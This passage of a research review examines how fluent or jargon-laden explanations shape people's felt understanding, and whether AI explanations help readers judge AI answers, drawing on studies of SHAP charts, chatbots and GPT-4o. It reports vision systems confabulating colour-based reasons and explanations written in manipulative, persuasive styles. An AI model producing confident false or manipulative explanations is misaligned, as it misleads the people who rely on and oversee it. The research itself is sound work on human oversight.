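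These experiments also don't show that anyone judged badly. The claims used in 2012 were made up, so readers had no true answer to find, and none of the later results separate right verdicts from wrong ones. It is reasonable, too, to be less persuaded by an argument one can't follow. The weaker interest in consulting an expert looks more like a mistake, since a claim about blood pressure is equally hard to check however simply it is described.

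Other groups have found weaker effects or none. Salzmann, Walther and Kaspar (2025), in *A new dimension of simplified science communication*, showed 179 students animated summaries of four psychology studies, in plain or scientific language. Students who saw the plain versions found the studies more credible (5.16 versus 4.56 out of 7) and were more confident that they could evaluate them (3.52 versus 3.11), but were not significantly more ready to make a decision without further information. Even after the plain versions, their average confidence was below the middle of the scale, so "overconfident" may be too strong a word for them.

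In the largest of these studies, *Jargon avoidance in the public communication of science* (Fick, Rudolph and Hendriks, 2025), 1,192 people read a text with more or less jargon and reported how much they agreed with it, how certain they were, and whether they wanted to consult an expert. Avoiding jargon had none of the bad effects that Scharrer's work predicts, and it made the author seem more honest and well-meaning. With so many participants, the researchers would probably have detected an effect as large as the ones Scharrer's team reported, though a text with little jargon to begin with might not produce one. The easiness effect seems to be real under some conditions, but smaller or less general than the early studies implied.

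### Jargon and self-rated knowledge

Research on jargon shows more closely how wording changes what people think of themselves. Bullock, Colón Amill and colleagues (2019), in *Jargon as a barrier to effective science communication*, had 650 American adults read three short paragraphs, on self-driving cars, surgical robots and the 3D printing of living tissue. One group's paragraphs each contained ten technical terms, which were replaced with plain equivalents for the other group. Readers of the plain paragraphs rated them easier to process, at 5.27 out of 7 compared with 4.57 for the technical version. Half of the participants could see a definition by moving the mouse over an underlined term, but this made no difference to how easy the text felt.

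A second paper from the same laboratory, *The Effects of Jargon on Processing Fluency, Self-Perceptions, and Scientific Engagement*, connects this to felt understanding. Jargon made people identify less with the scientific community, and those who identified less with it reported less interest in science and less understanding of it. On this account, wording affects how people see themselves, which then affects how much they think they know. Bullock and colleagues did not test comprehension, so readers of the plain paragraphs may have felt more knowledgeable because they had in fact learned more.

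Jargon can make an explanation more satisfying without making it easier to understand, so satisfaction does not depend only on ease. *How laypeople evaluate scientific explanations containing jargon*, by Cruz and Lombrozo, reports nine experiments with 6,698 people. One topic was why some candy gives off sparks of light when crushed. Participants found a circular explanation, which stated only that crushing the candy can result in visible light, poor, and gave it an average satisfaction rating of 2.8. Adding a mention of colliding "charged leptons" raised the rating by about 0.7 of a point, although participants did not find the explanation any easier to comprehend. Invented terms such as "dryholysis" had a similar effect in other explanations. Jargon did not increase satisfaction when the explanation was complete and described each step between the crushing and the light.

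Cruz and Lombrozo conclude that readers notice the gap in a circular explanation and assume the jargon fills it. Their last experiment suggests that this can also affect how people see their own abilities. Participants who read an explanation with jargon and then left the jargon out of their own were especially bad at predicting how highly others would rate what they had written.

So people can be satisfied with an explanation they find hard to understand. The same experiments give a reason to prefer plain wording, since laypeople could tell that the circular explanations were empty when they contained no technical terms. Plain wording may help people notice that an explanation is circular, but it did not help the physics students notice that a coherent explanation was wrong.

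People who find something difficult don't reliably ask for help, either, and may just give up. According to *Jargon in the Workplace Reduces Processing Fluency, Self-Efficacy, and Information Seeking* (2025), employees who encountered more jargon had less confidence in their own abilities and were less inclined to seek information.

### When ease is a good guide

Reading something into ease is not irrational in general. People who understand a subject often explain it better than people who don't, and a true statement usually fits better with the other things a reader knows. Reber and Christian Unkelbach argued in 2010 that ease is a valid sign of truth as long as most of what people come across is true. Bayes' rule, which gives the right way to update a probability on new evidence, makes the condition precise:

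odds of being right, given ease = odds beforehand × P(easy | right) / P(easy | wrong)

Suppose that 80% of the correct explanations in a field are easy to read, but only 40% of the wrong ones are. A reader who gives an explanation a 50% chance of being correct should raise that to 67% after finding it easy to read. If wrong explanations are as easy to read as correct ones, ease should not change the estimate. The two physics videos were a pair of this kind. Ease of reading is evidence that an AI explanation is correct only if the model writes less clearly when it is wrong.

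Clear presentation can also improve understanding. Salzmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which plain summaries and video abstracts improved both comprehension and people's sense of having understood, compared with ordinary scientific abstracts. Fort and Shulman describe another in which people who saw a health infographic were better at identifying false health news than people who had read a news story, and more confident than people who had seen nothing. When confidence rises together with the ability to tell false news from true, the extra confidence may be deserved.

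People's sense of what they have learned is moderately accurate, and more so after a delay. Fraundorf, Caddick and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive perspectives on maintaining physicians’ medical expertise*, report from a meta-analysis that people's predictions of what they will remember correlate at 0.42 with their later performance if they make them right after studying, and at 0.75 if they wait. This is probably because freshly studied material is still in mind and feels known, whereas later people have to try to retrieve it, which tests whether they remember it. A judge who gives a verdict immediately after reading an explanation is in the same position as someone who makes a prediction right after studying.

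People can also stop relying on ease when they see where it comes from. In a 2006 study by Daniel Oppenheimer, readers thought an author was less intelligent when the essay was in an ugly font. When the text was hard to read because the printer was obviously low on toner, they overcompensated in the author's favor. Ease may be harder to notice than difficulty, though, and few readers ask why a paragraph was easy to read. Scharrer and colleagues had their students write to a fictional friend explaining their verdicts on the climate texts. Over a third mentioned how hard the text was to understand after reading a difficult one, but only 14% or fewer mentioned how clear it was after reading an easy one.

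Esser and colleagues cite research in which people used ease to judge whether they knew something only when they had no other informative cue. In their small experiment, 26 people practiced a repeating sequence of key presses, sometimes at a steady rhythm and sometimes at an irregular one. When the rhythm was steady, they were later better at telling the practiced sequence from new ones, but no more inclined to call a sequence familiar. Because they had practiced with both rhythms, they apparently didn't mistake the smoothness of the steady one for familiarity and could use it to notice finer differences. Recognizing key presses is very different from evaluating an argument, but the result shows that ease can help people tell things apart without making them more lenient.

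Ease that comes from an unrelated task seems to have little effect on judgments of truth. Fort and Shulman had 1,019 people do something easy or difficult, such as naming two or eight leaders of technology companies, and then judge whether 20 statements were true. The easy tasks felt easier, but the two groups were practically the same in how well they distinguished true statements from false ones (a d' of 0.98 against 0.99) and in how readily they called statements true. Fort and Shulman conclude that ease may help people detect misinformation by making them feel more capable. They base this on correlations between felt ease, felt capability and accuracy, since the easy tasks did not make people feel more capable on average.

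Finally, ease of reading may not have much effect unless people also have something harder to compare with. Esser and colleagues describe studies in which easy material seemed truer only to people who had also met difficult material in the same test. In Scharrer's 2017 and 2021 studies, each participant read both easy and difficult texts. Fick and colleagues gave each person a single text and found no harm, while Salzmann and colleagues showed each person only one kind of summary and found a modest rise in confidence. These studies differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be conclusive. But if contrast does matter, people who read uniformly smooth AI prose all day might gradually stop taking its smoothness as a sign of anything, and a half-hour experiment could not detect this change.

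## Studies that test what readers understood from an AI explanation

The experiments on devices, lectures and articles suggest that readers may overrate what they learn from AI explanations. To check, researchers have to ask people how well they understood an explanation and then test them on it. The earliest studies of this kind tested how well people understood the model rather than the subject. They are now mostly of historical interest because they used systems that scored loan applications or answered simple questions about pictures, and few people see AI explanations in that form today. But the researchers knew what those systems would do, or could not do, so they could mark people's beliefs about them right or wrong, which is much harder with a chatbot.

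### Explaining a prediction fact by fact

*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) seems to be the first study to look systematically for an illusion of explanatory depth in readers of AI explanations. Participants played private lenders on a fictional website. For each loan applicant, a model estimated the risk of a missed payment from seven facts, such as credit history and number of dependents. The model combined the votes of 100 decision trees, too many for anyone to follow by reading them.

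The explanations came from SHAP, a widely used tool that divides each prediction among the facts behind it:

predicted risk = average risk + contribution of fact 1 + contribution of fact 2 + …

The average risk was 32%. For one applicant, having three or more dependents lowered the prediction by 7 points. Each contribution is a Shapley value, a concept from game theory. It is how much adding the fact changes the prediction, averaged over every order in which the facts could be added.

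Contributions are easy to read one at a time, but they don't show how facts combine. Suppose a simpler model gives self-employed people in rural areas a risk of 60% and everyone else a risk of 20%, and that the four combinations of job and address are equally common. The average risk is then 30%. For a self-employed rural applicant, the explanation adds 15 points for self-employment and 15 for the address, which brings the total to 60%. For a self-employed applicant in a city, whose predicted risk is 20%, self-employment adds only 5 points. A reader who saw only the first explanation might wrongly conclude that self-employment always adds 15.

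Chromik and colleagues adapted the original procedure of rating, explaining and rating again. Forty people recruited through a university mailing list took part on a video call with a moderator, and 107 online workers with degrees took part unsupervised. The online group first studied the predictions without explanations. Both groups then explored the explanations, wrote down how the model worked, took a test and saw their results. Participants rated their understanding after every stage, on a scale where 4 meant knowing the relative importance of the facts and 7 meant also knowing their exact effects and how they interact.

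| Average self-rating (1–7) | Moderated (40 people) | Online (107 people) |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an explanation | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations raised the online group's ratings by 0.42 of a point, which supports the first link in the chain. The test had eight questions. Six asked which of five risk bands the model would put an applicant in, and two asked for the riskiest or safest of three applicants. On average, the moderated group got 2.85 questions right and the online group got 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing. So people had learned something about the model, but not enough to predict it well.

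It is less clear how far they overrated themselves, because someone who knows only the relative importance of the facts can honestly choose a 4 and still pick the wrong risk band. Nobody took the test after seeing only predictions, so we can't tell from the study whether the explanations improved performance on it.

The moderated participants' ratings fell when they had to write an explanation, as in the original experiments. The online participants' ratings hardly changed until they saw how badly they had done on the test. They had spent under four minutes exploring the explanations, compared with nearly ten in the moderated group, and their predictions were less accurate but more confident. Chromik and colleagues conclude that explaining something to oneself corrects overconfidence only in people who put some effort into it. The moderator's presence may also have made people more modest.

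Anyone might lower their rating after a bad test result, so the last drop is weaker evidence of an illusion than a drop after writing. But it took the online group's average well below its level before they saw any explanation. Six of the moderated participants thought aloud, and their comments suggest where the errors came from. They understood why the model had scored a particular applicant as it did, but struggled to tell which of those reasons applied more generally. One decided that self-employed people in rural areas were high risk and missed that another factor, such as gender, also mattered.

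### Reading too much into a clear explanation

Readers can form false beliefs from an accurate explanation if they infer something it doesn't support. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2024) tested for this with 200 people in Britain. The models predicted disease risk from health measures such as glucose and body mass index, and were simple enough for the researchers to guarantee that every explanation was correct. Each participant saw four kinds of explanation and, for each kind, judged two statements as true, false or impossible to infer. The explanation contained enough information to settle only one of the two.

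One kind of explanation was a colored map showing how a person's result would change if two of their measures changed. Software had picked the two measures at random. Participants then read the statement that the two measures on the map, BMI and glucose, were the most influential of the seven for this person. The map does not show this, but it is natural to assume, since people who draw charts usually choose what matters most.

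Participants correctly judged the statement they could settle 85% of the time with the map, 68% with a bar chart of each measure's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual explanation (the smallest change that would reverse the result), and 50% with the model itself, shown as an equation or a tree. They did much worse on statements they could not settle. Even with counterfactual explanations, where they did best, only 39% recognized that the answer was impossible to infer, compared with the 33% expected from guessing among three options.

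Xuan and colleagues found that people over-read the map and the bar chart more than the counterfactual explanation, but not significantly more than the model itself, which people found hard. These data support a narrower claim than the researchers' conclusion that the explanations people find easiest are also the most misleading, because a difficult explanation doesn't reliably make readers careful.

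The confidence ratings are more relevant to the concern about judges. When people could infer from the explanation whether a statement was true or false, those who judged it correctly were more confident than those who didn't. When they couldn't, those who wrongly answered "true" or "false" were more confident than those who correctly answered "cannot infer", significantly so for the bar chart and the model itself. The survey format may explain part of this difference. People who take surveys expect questions to have answers, and some may have chosen "cannot infer" because they were unsure, not because they had noticed a limit of the explanation.

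### Systems that could not see color

Readers may also draw conclusions about what a system can do. In *The Illusion of Competence*, Sieker, Junker and colleagues (2024) showed 160 people pictures, each with a question about it and an AI system's answer. Half of the participants also read the system's explanation. For half of the items, the system had received the picture in gray, while participants saw it in color. The researchers chose items that the systems had answered correctly in color and wrongly in gray.

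The researchers expected the explanations to reveal that the systems had no access to color, but the systems guessed at the colors instead. Given a gray version of a summer scene, one system answered that the season was fall "because the trees are green and the grass is dry". On a five-point scale, people who saw only the wrong answers rated the systems' ability to recognize colors at 1.7 to 1.8 on average, depending on the system and the set of pictures. People who also saw explanations gave average ratings of 1.9 to 2.4. Ratings of every other ability were also higher with explanations, and average ratings of overall competence rose from 1.6–1.9 to 1.9–2.2.

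"Illusion of competence" is a strong term for this result, because participants could see that the answers were wrong and thought the systems were poor with or without explanations. Some of the increase in ratings may have been justified. On average, ratings for recognizing materials and shapes rose the most, and removing color does not stop a system from recognizing shapes. The clearest mistake was in the color ratings, which rose with explanations even though color recognition was the one ability the researchers had removed.

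### Explanations that improved understanding of the model

Unlike these studies, *Why not both?* (Papantonis and Belle, 2023) tested whether people with an explanation knew more about the model than people without one. In the study, 112 Americans guessed whether various people earned over $100,000 a year, with help from a model. One group saw only the model's predictions, and two groups also saw information about how reliable these were. A fourth group saw all of this plus SHAP charts of which facts had affected the prediction for that person and the model's predictions in general. Everyone did 12 practice rounds in which they learned the right answer, then 16 rounds in which they didn't, and finally a nine-question test about the model.

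The group given explanations did better than the group given only predictions at naming the facts that mattered most and least, saying what change would reverse a prediction, and predicting the model's output for someone new. When asked which fact had mattered most for a particular person, 64% of the group given explanations answered correctly, and nobody in the other three groups did. Most of the answers were not stated in the charts, so people must have worked them out. The groups did not differ on two questions about whether the model's prediction was correct, which is what a judge has to decide.

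People's ratings of their own understanding did not track their test scores. Those who saw explanations rated their understanding higher than those who saw only reliability information, but no higher than those who saw only the model's predictions. The gap between felt and tested understanding was therefore widest among people who saw only predictions. Papantonis and Belle suggest that people assume a model reasons as they do, and that reminders of its uncertainty undermine this assumption.

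The comparison is not quite fair, because people in the explanation group had to pass a short quiz on reading the charts to stay in the study. The quiz removed some of the people who would have misread them. A judge who gets an explanation without any training is more like the online workers in Chromik's study.

Tested understanding can also rise without people noticing. Xuan and colleagues describe an experiment by Cheng and colleagues on a university admissions algorithm. Seeing the algorithm's inner workings improved people's tested understanding, but they didn't feel that they understood it better, possibly because there was too much to take in. The Harvard physics students similarly learned more from the classes that felt less instructive.

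### A rise in felt understanding without a test

Language models can now describe such charts in words. In *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026) showed 128 people charts explaining the predictions of seven AI systems, for tasks from credit risk to faulty circuit boards. Each person saw every chart twice, once without text and once with a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. Half of them saw the versions with text first. Agreement with the statement "I understand how the model works" was 3.96 out of 5 with the text and 3.61 without it, and trust in the prediction was 4.01 with the text and 3.76 without it. Understanding ratings were higher with the text for all seven charts, and the increase was largest among people who rarely used such tools.

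The researchers did not test what anyone understood, so three accounts fit these results. The text may have taught people what the charts meant, so that they were right to feel better informed. It may have taught them nothing and only made the charts feel less intimidating. Or it may have led some of them to false conclusions that they found satisfying, as the incorrect physics video did. The first link in the chain holds under all three accounts, but the second holds only under the last two.

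Readers could plausibly have really learned something from the text that accompanied the circuit board chart. It told them that a yellow area showed where the model had detected an anomaly, but did not show why the anomaly had occurred or what kind of defect it was. Xuan's participants overlooked this sort of limit. However, the text also said that such charts had raised inspectors' detection of defects from 82% to 93% in an earlier study, which is a reason to trust the system but doesn't help anyone understand how it works.

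Truss and colleagues calculate that nearly all of the rise in trust went together with the rise in felt understanding, but they note that this does not show that one caused the other. Participants rated both for the same page, so a good overall impression of the text could have raised both ratings.

### The same text with and without a chatbot

A chatbot's explanation of a subject may teach the reader about the world as well as about the chatbot. The preprint *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports the experiment that comes closest to testing for an illusion of understanding in this setting, with 102 university students. One group put four questions to a custom version of ChatGPT, which gave answers that the researchers had fixed in advance. A second group received the same texts directly, and a third received nothing. The students then predicted how well they could explain the answers,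 wrote their explanations and rated them.

Self-ratings fell furthest from the prediction among the students who had used the chatbot. Their explanations were also less accurate than those of the students who had received the texts directly, according to human coders and automatic measures such as length and similarity of meaning.

Giving both groups the same texts was a clever design choice. In most comparisons of a chatbot with another source, the chatbot's answers are also shorter, clearer or better aimed at the question, and any of these could affect how much people learn and how much they think they have learned. Because the texts here were identical, the difference must come from how students got them. It might matter that students thought an AI had written the text, that they had asked for it themselves, or that a chat window encourages skimming, but the experiment can't separate these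 possibilities.

The study also doesn't test whether fluent prose makes readers overconfident. Both groups read equally fluent text, so fluency cannot explain why one overestimated its understanding more than the other. To test this, the chatbot would have to give some students a smooth answer and others a clumsy one with the same content.

The result fits the experiments in which searching the internet made people feel more knowledgeable, but it needs repeating because each group had only about 34 students. The chatbot group's self-ratings could also have dropped more because those students wrote worse explanations and noticed, even if they started out no more confident than the others. They would still have expected to explain more than they could, but the cause would be weaker learning rather than inflated confidence.

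### Solving problems with a chatbot

A larger study measured how well people thought they had done, rather than how well they thought they understood. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the admission test for US law schools. Participants had to consult ChatGPT (GPT-4o) at least once per problem. They got 12.98 problems right on average, compared with 9.45 for people in an earlier study who worked on the same problems without help, and 13.65 for ChatGPT alone.

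Participants estimated that they had solved 16.5 out of 20, or 82.5%, but they had actually solved 64.9%, so they overestimated their scores by about 18 percentage points. Their confidence in individual answers was not very informative, averaging 82 out of 100 for right answers and 77 for wrong ones. In a random pair of one right and one wrong answer from the same person, the right one had the higher confidence about 62% of the time, where 50% would mean that confidence carried no information. Fernandes and colleagues found the same pattern in a second study with 452 people, in which they included their own group without AI and paid people for accurate self-estimates.

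Participants already expected to get 15.96 problems right before they read any of ChatGPT's explanations, so the explanations do not account for most of their overestimate. They also thought that ChatGPT alone would solve 16.5 of the problems, and raised this to 17.7 afterwards. They seem to have overrated ChatGPT and assumed that their own scores would be high as a result, and the 20 conversations did not correct them.

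This kind of overconfidence depends on how good the model is. With a model that solved nearly every problem, an estimate of 16.5 would be too low, even if nobody had become better at logic. Fernandes and colleagues didn't test people without the chatbot afterwards, so their results don't show what anyone had learned.

People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more (a correlation of 0.21), so this result is no evidence that familiarity with AI protects people from overestimating themselves.

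### Learning from a chatbot or from the web

The most extensive evidence on learning points away from overconfidence in one important respect. In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search*, Melumad and Yun (2025) report seven experiments in which 10,462 people learned about a topic using either a chatbot or a web search, then wrote advice on it for a friend. Melumad writes in her essay *Learning With AI Falls Short Compared to Old-Fashioned Web Search* that the chatbot users put less effort into the advice and produced shorter, more generic texts with fewer facts. In one experiment, 1,501 readers who did not know where the advice came from found the chatbot users' advice less helpful and less trustworthy.

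The chatbot users appeared to have learned less than people who had to click through web pages, and they also felt that they had learned less. This suggests that people can sometimes tell when their learning has been shallow. If a fluent summary had created a strong illusion of understanding, the chatbot users should have felt they had learned at least as much as the other group.

Melumad and Yun attribute the shallowness to the ready-made summary, which saves users the work of finding and combining sources. In some experiments they gave both groups the same facts, and the difference remained. They assessed depth using participants' own reports, human judges and software that analyzed the texts, according to Science News Explores' *Chatbots may make learning feel easy — but it’s shallow*. None of these measures strictly tests understanding, because people who write a short, bland note to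 an imaginary friend may know more than they wrote down.

These experiments compared learning from a chatbot with learning from web search. They did not also measure how much people's sense of understanding rose from its starting point, which matters most for judges. A chatbot may teach people less than 20 minutes of searching does, but still teach them more than no explanation would and make them feel that they understand more than they did before.

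### Where studies find learning

Many trials in education have found that students who use AI tools score higher on tests. *The Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence in Undergraduate Health Professions Education*, a review of randomized trials, pooled 12 trials of learning aids based on language models, with 955 students. The aids raised scores on tests of theoretical knowledge by about half a standard deviation. Results varied so much, however, that the predicted effect in a new trial ranged from a large loss (−0.81) to a very large gain (1.88), and the reviewers rated the certainty of the evidence as very low. *The calculator analogy*, an article on the use of language models in education, describes four other meta-analyses from 2025 that also found moderate to large gains in achievement and knowledge.

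A person who feels better informed after using an AI may have learned something. Whether a study finds learning or a gap between felt and actual understanding seems to depend a good deal on what people do with the explanation. Students can return to a learning aid, do exercises and have their mistakes corrected. The people in Papantonis and Belle's study had a dozen practice rounds with the right answers provided. Chromik's online workers explored for a few minutes and rated themselves four times before getting any corrections at the end.

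A test can also overstate what people have learned if they can still use the AI while taking it. Fernandes and colleagues cite an experiment by Bastani and colleagues in which ChatGPT improved students' performance in mathematics by 48%, but the same students did 17% worse than a control group in exams without it. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a similar contrast, in which undergraduates who used ChatGPT reported more mental engagement but did worse on a knowledge test than students who studied in the usual way.

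Finally, tests differ in how far they go beyond what the explanation covered. Xuan's participants did fairly well on what the easier explanations covered and badly on what those explanations left out. Papantonis and Belle's participants could apply what they had read to new cases, but were no better at spotting the model's errors. A student can do well on an exam by absorbing a correct explanation, but a judge doesn't know in advance whether the explanation is correct, and usually reads it once, with no exercises and no one to check the verdict.

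## Studies of whether explanations help people catch wrong AI answers

A judge who overrates their own understanding does harm only when they accept a wrong answer. The studies in this section therefore test whether people who read an AI system's answer and explanation can tell if the answer is right, and measure how sure they are. Some have no comparison group that judged answers without explanations, which limits what they can show.

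### What people think a model knows

In the first of two main experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, 122 Americans each read AI models' answers to 40 questions, with the explanations the models wrote by default, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. Some judged answers from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 to multiple-choice questions on subjects such as high-school physics and world history, while others judged GPT-4o's short answers to trivia questions.

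The researchers compared these ratings with the model's confidence, which participants couldn't see. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, the researchers showed the model its own answer, asked whether it was true, and took the probability it assigned to "true".

The researchers used two measures. To calculate calibration error, they sorted ratings into bands, found the gap between each band's average rating and the share of its answers that were right, and averaged the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more ratings. The second measure, also used in the study of logic problems solved with ChatGPT, is how often a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one (50% is chance). The last row for each measure comes from a second experiment, in which the wording of the explanation matched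 the model's confidence.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error: model's own confidence | 0.104 | 0.154 | 0.141 |
| Calibration error: people, default explanations | 0.264 | 0.291 | 0.165 |
| Calibration error: people, matched wording | 0.150 | 0.225 | 0.111 |
| Right answer rated higher: model's own confidence | 75% | 75% | 78% |
| Right answer rated higher: people, default explanations | 59% | 60% | 59% |
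| Right answer rated higher: people, matched wording | 69% | 65% | 69% |

People who read default explanations were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They scored 59% (a d' of about 0.3 on the equal-width bell curves described earlier), while the models' internal probabilities scored 75% (a d' of about 1). Those probabilities contained a good deal of information about which answers were wrong, but little of that information reached readers. People who thought they knew a topic well were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who didn't.

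On the multiple-choice questions, most of the calibration error was overconfidence. The selection of questions may explain part of this for some models, because Steyvers and colleagues deliberately included many that the models were unsure about. GPT-4o got 85% right in a sample of 5,000 trivia questions but only 63% of those in the experiment, so someone who expected its usual accuracy would have looked overconfident. The selection can't explain the results for PaLM 2, which was right about half the time on both the full set and the selected questions, and it doesn't explain why people were so poor at picking out the wrong answers.

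### Length and expressions of doubt

The first experiment can't show whether explanations made people more confident, because everyone in it read one. The second comes closer. Another 179 people read answers that gave the model's confidence as "sure", "somewhat sure" or "not sure", followed by a long explanation, a short one or none. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the versions without an explanation had about nine.

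People were more confident in an answer when it came with a short explanation than with none, and most confident when the explanation was long. The data were 25 times as likely if long explanations raised confidence above short ones as if they didn't. But long explanations didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones. People rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% of the time with none.

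Both figures are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the researchers varied the model's stated confidence regardless of its actual confidence. People reasonably gave lower ratings to answers with "I am not sure", but in this experiment that phrase was unrelated to whether the answer was right.

Steyvers and colleagues estimated what would happen if the wording did reflect the model's internal confidence by keeping only the ratings where the two matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "not sure" when its confidence was 0.65 or lower and "sure" when it was above 0.75. In the ratings they kept, calibration error was lower and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

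The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose the cutoffs that gave the best results on the same data. Averaged over all the cutoffs they tried for GPT-3.5, the calibration error was 0.203 instead of 0.150, and people rated the right answer higher 65% of the time instead of 69%. Both results are still better than with default explanations.

Asking the models to express doubt also changed the content of some explanations. For example, GPT-3.5 correctly answered that two carts that collide and stick together end up with the same velocity. When told to explain why it was unsure, it suggested that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. A reader who lowered their rating may have been responding to this bad argument as well as to the words "not completely sure". In another experiment, with 81 people, the researchers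 had the models rewrite their default explanations to sound more or less certain, and got similar results.

On the multiple-choice questions, participants also had to choose an answer. They agreed with the model 82% of the time, and matched wording did not make their answers more accurate. People could recognize a doubtful answer but didn't know enough to find a better one. That lack of knowledge would matter less for a judge who only has to accept or reject an answer.

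### The exam study in detail

Palod and colleagues' study of the Indian entrance exam can show more directly how explanations affect verdicts, because it included a group without explanations. They assigned 25 people to each of five conditions. Everyone judged four right and four wrong answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. One group saw only the answers. The other groups also saw either the model's reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a one-sided explanation, or a two-sided explanation, which gives reasons for and against the answer. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct verdict.

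The paper reports the hit rate, H, under the name "recall". It also reports "precision", the share of accepted answers that are right. Since half of all the answers were right, the false-alarm rate follows from these two:

F = H × (1 − precision) / precision

With one-sided explanations, recall was 75.0% and precision was 56.2%, so F = 0.75 × 0.438 / 0.562, or about 58%. The same calculation for every condition gives the following.

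| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted (H) | Wrong answers accepted (F) | Discrimination (d') | Acceptance bias (c) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.19 | −0.18 | 54% |
| Summary of the trace | 65% | 52% | 0.32 | −0.21 | 56% |
| One-sided explanation | 75% | 58% | 0.46 | −0.44 | 58% |
| Two-sided explanation | 68% | 47% | 0.54 | −0.19 | 60% |
| Reasoning trace | 76% | 55% | 0.57 | −0.42 | 60% |

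The paper's separately listed acceptance rates differ slightly from these but put the five conditions in the same order. The values given earlier, 0.16 for answers alone and 0.44 for one-sided explanations, come from that separate list.

One-sided explanations raised acceptance of right answers more than of wrong ones, so they were not purely persuasive. Reasoning traces were not purely persuasive either, since they had the highest d' (a measure of how well people told right answers from wrong ones), although Palod and colleagues also describe them as persuasive but not informative.

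They conclude that only two-sided explanations really improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. The table doesn't support such a sharp distinction, since the d' for two-sided explanations lies between those for one-sided explanations and traces. Only two-sided explanations, however, left acceptance bias unchanged. People who read them accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones than people who saw only the answer.

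The sample is too small to settle any of this. Each condition has about 100 verdicts on right answers and 100 on wrong ones. If the verdicts were all independent, the standard error would be about 0.18 for each d' and about 0.26 for the difference between two conditions. The rise in d' from 0.19 to 0.46 is about one standard error and could easily be chance, as could the rise to 0.54 with two-sided explanations. The drop in c with one-sided explanations is about two standard errors, which is somewhat better evidence that they made people more lenient. Even this is less certain than it looks, because some people are more lenient than others and each group had only 25 people.

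The paper's tests are not fully consistent. In a statistical model that accounts for differences between people and questions, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with one-sided explanations as with two-sided ones (p = 0.017). Accuracy was also significantly higher with two-sided explanations than with answers alone. But a direct comparison estimated the gain in accuracy at 7.3 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 17.

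It is also unclear why two-sided explanations would help, because the reasons against an answer could have little substance. For a calculus problem that the model had solved correctly, these reasons were mostly slips that someone could have made, such as getting −1 instead of 1 for one of the integrals, with no claim that the solution contained them. Reading a list of possible errors may just remind people that the answer could be wrong.

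Explanations seemed to help people who couldn't solve the problem themselves. They judged 47% of the answers correctly without an explanation, 51% with a one-sided explanation, and between 57% and 59% with the other kinds. People who said they knew the answer immediately did best with no explanation or only a summary, judging around 80% correctly, compared with 62% with a two-sided explanation. These groups are smaller still, so the figures are only suggestive.

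### When readers follow the AI more but do no better

Larger studies also find that people follow an AI system more often when it gives explanations. Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested whether this depends on how persuasive the explanation is. They had 320 people read short profiles and predict either whether a student would pass a course or whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and others also read an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. After each of the 20 cases, participants learned whether they had been right.

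People followed the AI significantly more often when it gave neutral explanations than when it gave none. Extremely persuasive explanations, which contained some exaggerated and manipulative language, had less effect than neutral ones, though the researchers had expected people to follow the AI more as explanations became more persuasive. The style of explanation made no significant difference to accuracy, which the researchers had expected more persuasive explanations to reduce. It also had no clear effect on how well people's confidence tracked their accuracy.

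With an AI that is usually right, following it more often should have made people more accurate. In a choice between two options,

accuracy = p × R₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − R₂)

where p is the share of predictions that are right, R₁ is how often people follow right predictions, and R₂ is how often they follow wrong ones. If p is 0.7, following right predictions 3 points more often adds 2.1 points to accuracy, and following wrong ones 7 points more often takes them away again. For accuracy to stay level while reliance rises, people must therefore become much readier to follow wrong predictions than right ones.

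Marusich and colleagues looked at right and wrong AI predictions separately. People who saw only the predictions followed the right ones noticeably more often than the wrong ones, and this difference was smaller among people who also saw explanations. The researchers had not planned this analysis, so the result needs confirming.

The explanations also had little chance of helping in this task. When GPT-4o explained why a student would pass, it could only interpret facts that participants could already see, such as study time and absences. A solution to a mathematics problem, by contrast, contains steps that a reader can check.

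### Medical students and doctors

Medical explanations usually contain claims that a trained reader can check. For *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* (2025), Khanna, Wang and colleagues gave 257 medical students in China 15 cases each, with five drugs to choose from in each case. Students divided 100 points among the drugs according to how likely each was to be right, saw GPT-4o's recommendation, and divided the points again. Half of them also read its explanation. For example, the explanation for a man with a past heart attack and high blood fats compared his test results with the recommended targets and argued for one drug over another. GPT-4o was right in 73% of cases, and the students had scored 62% on similar questions without help.

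Students who read explanations were 6.3 percentage points more accurate than students who saw only recommendations when GPT-4o was right, and 4.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. Another draft of the paper, *AI Transparency Paradox*, reports a gain of 4.3 points and a loss of 4.6, so the sizes seem to depend on the analysis. In both versions, explanations increased the AI's influence whether or not it was right, which is close to a pure shift in acceptance bias.

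On average, the students still benefited:

0.73 × 6.3 − 0.27 × 4.9 ≈ 3.3 points

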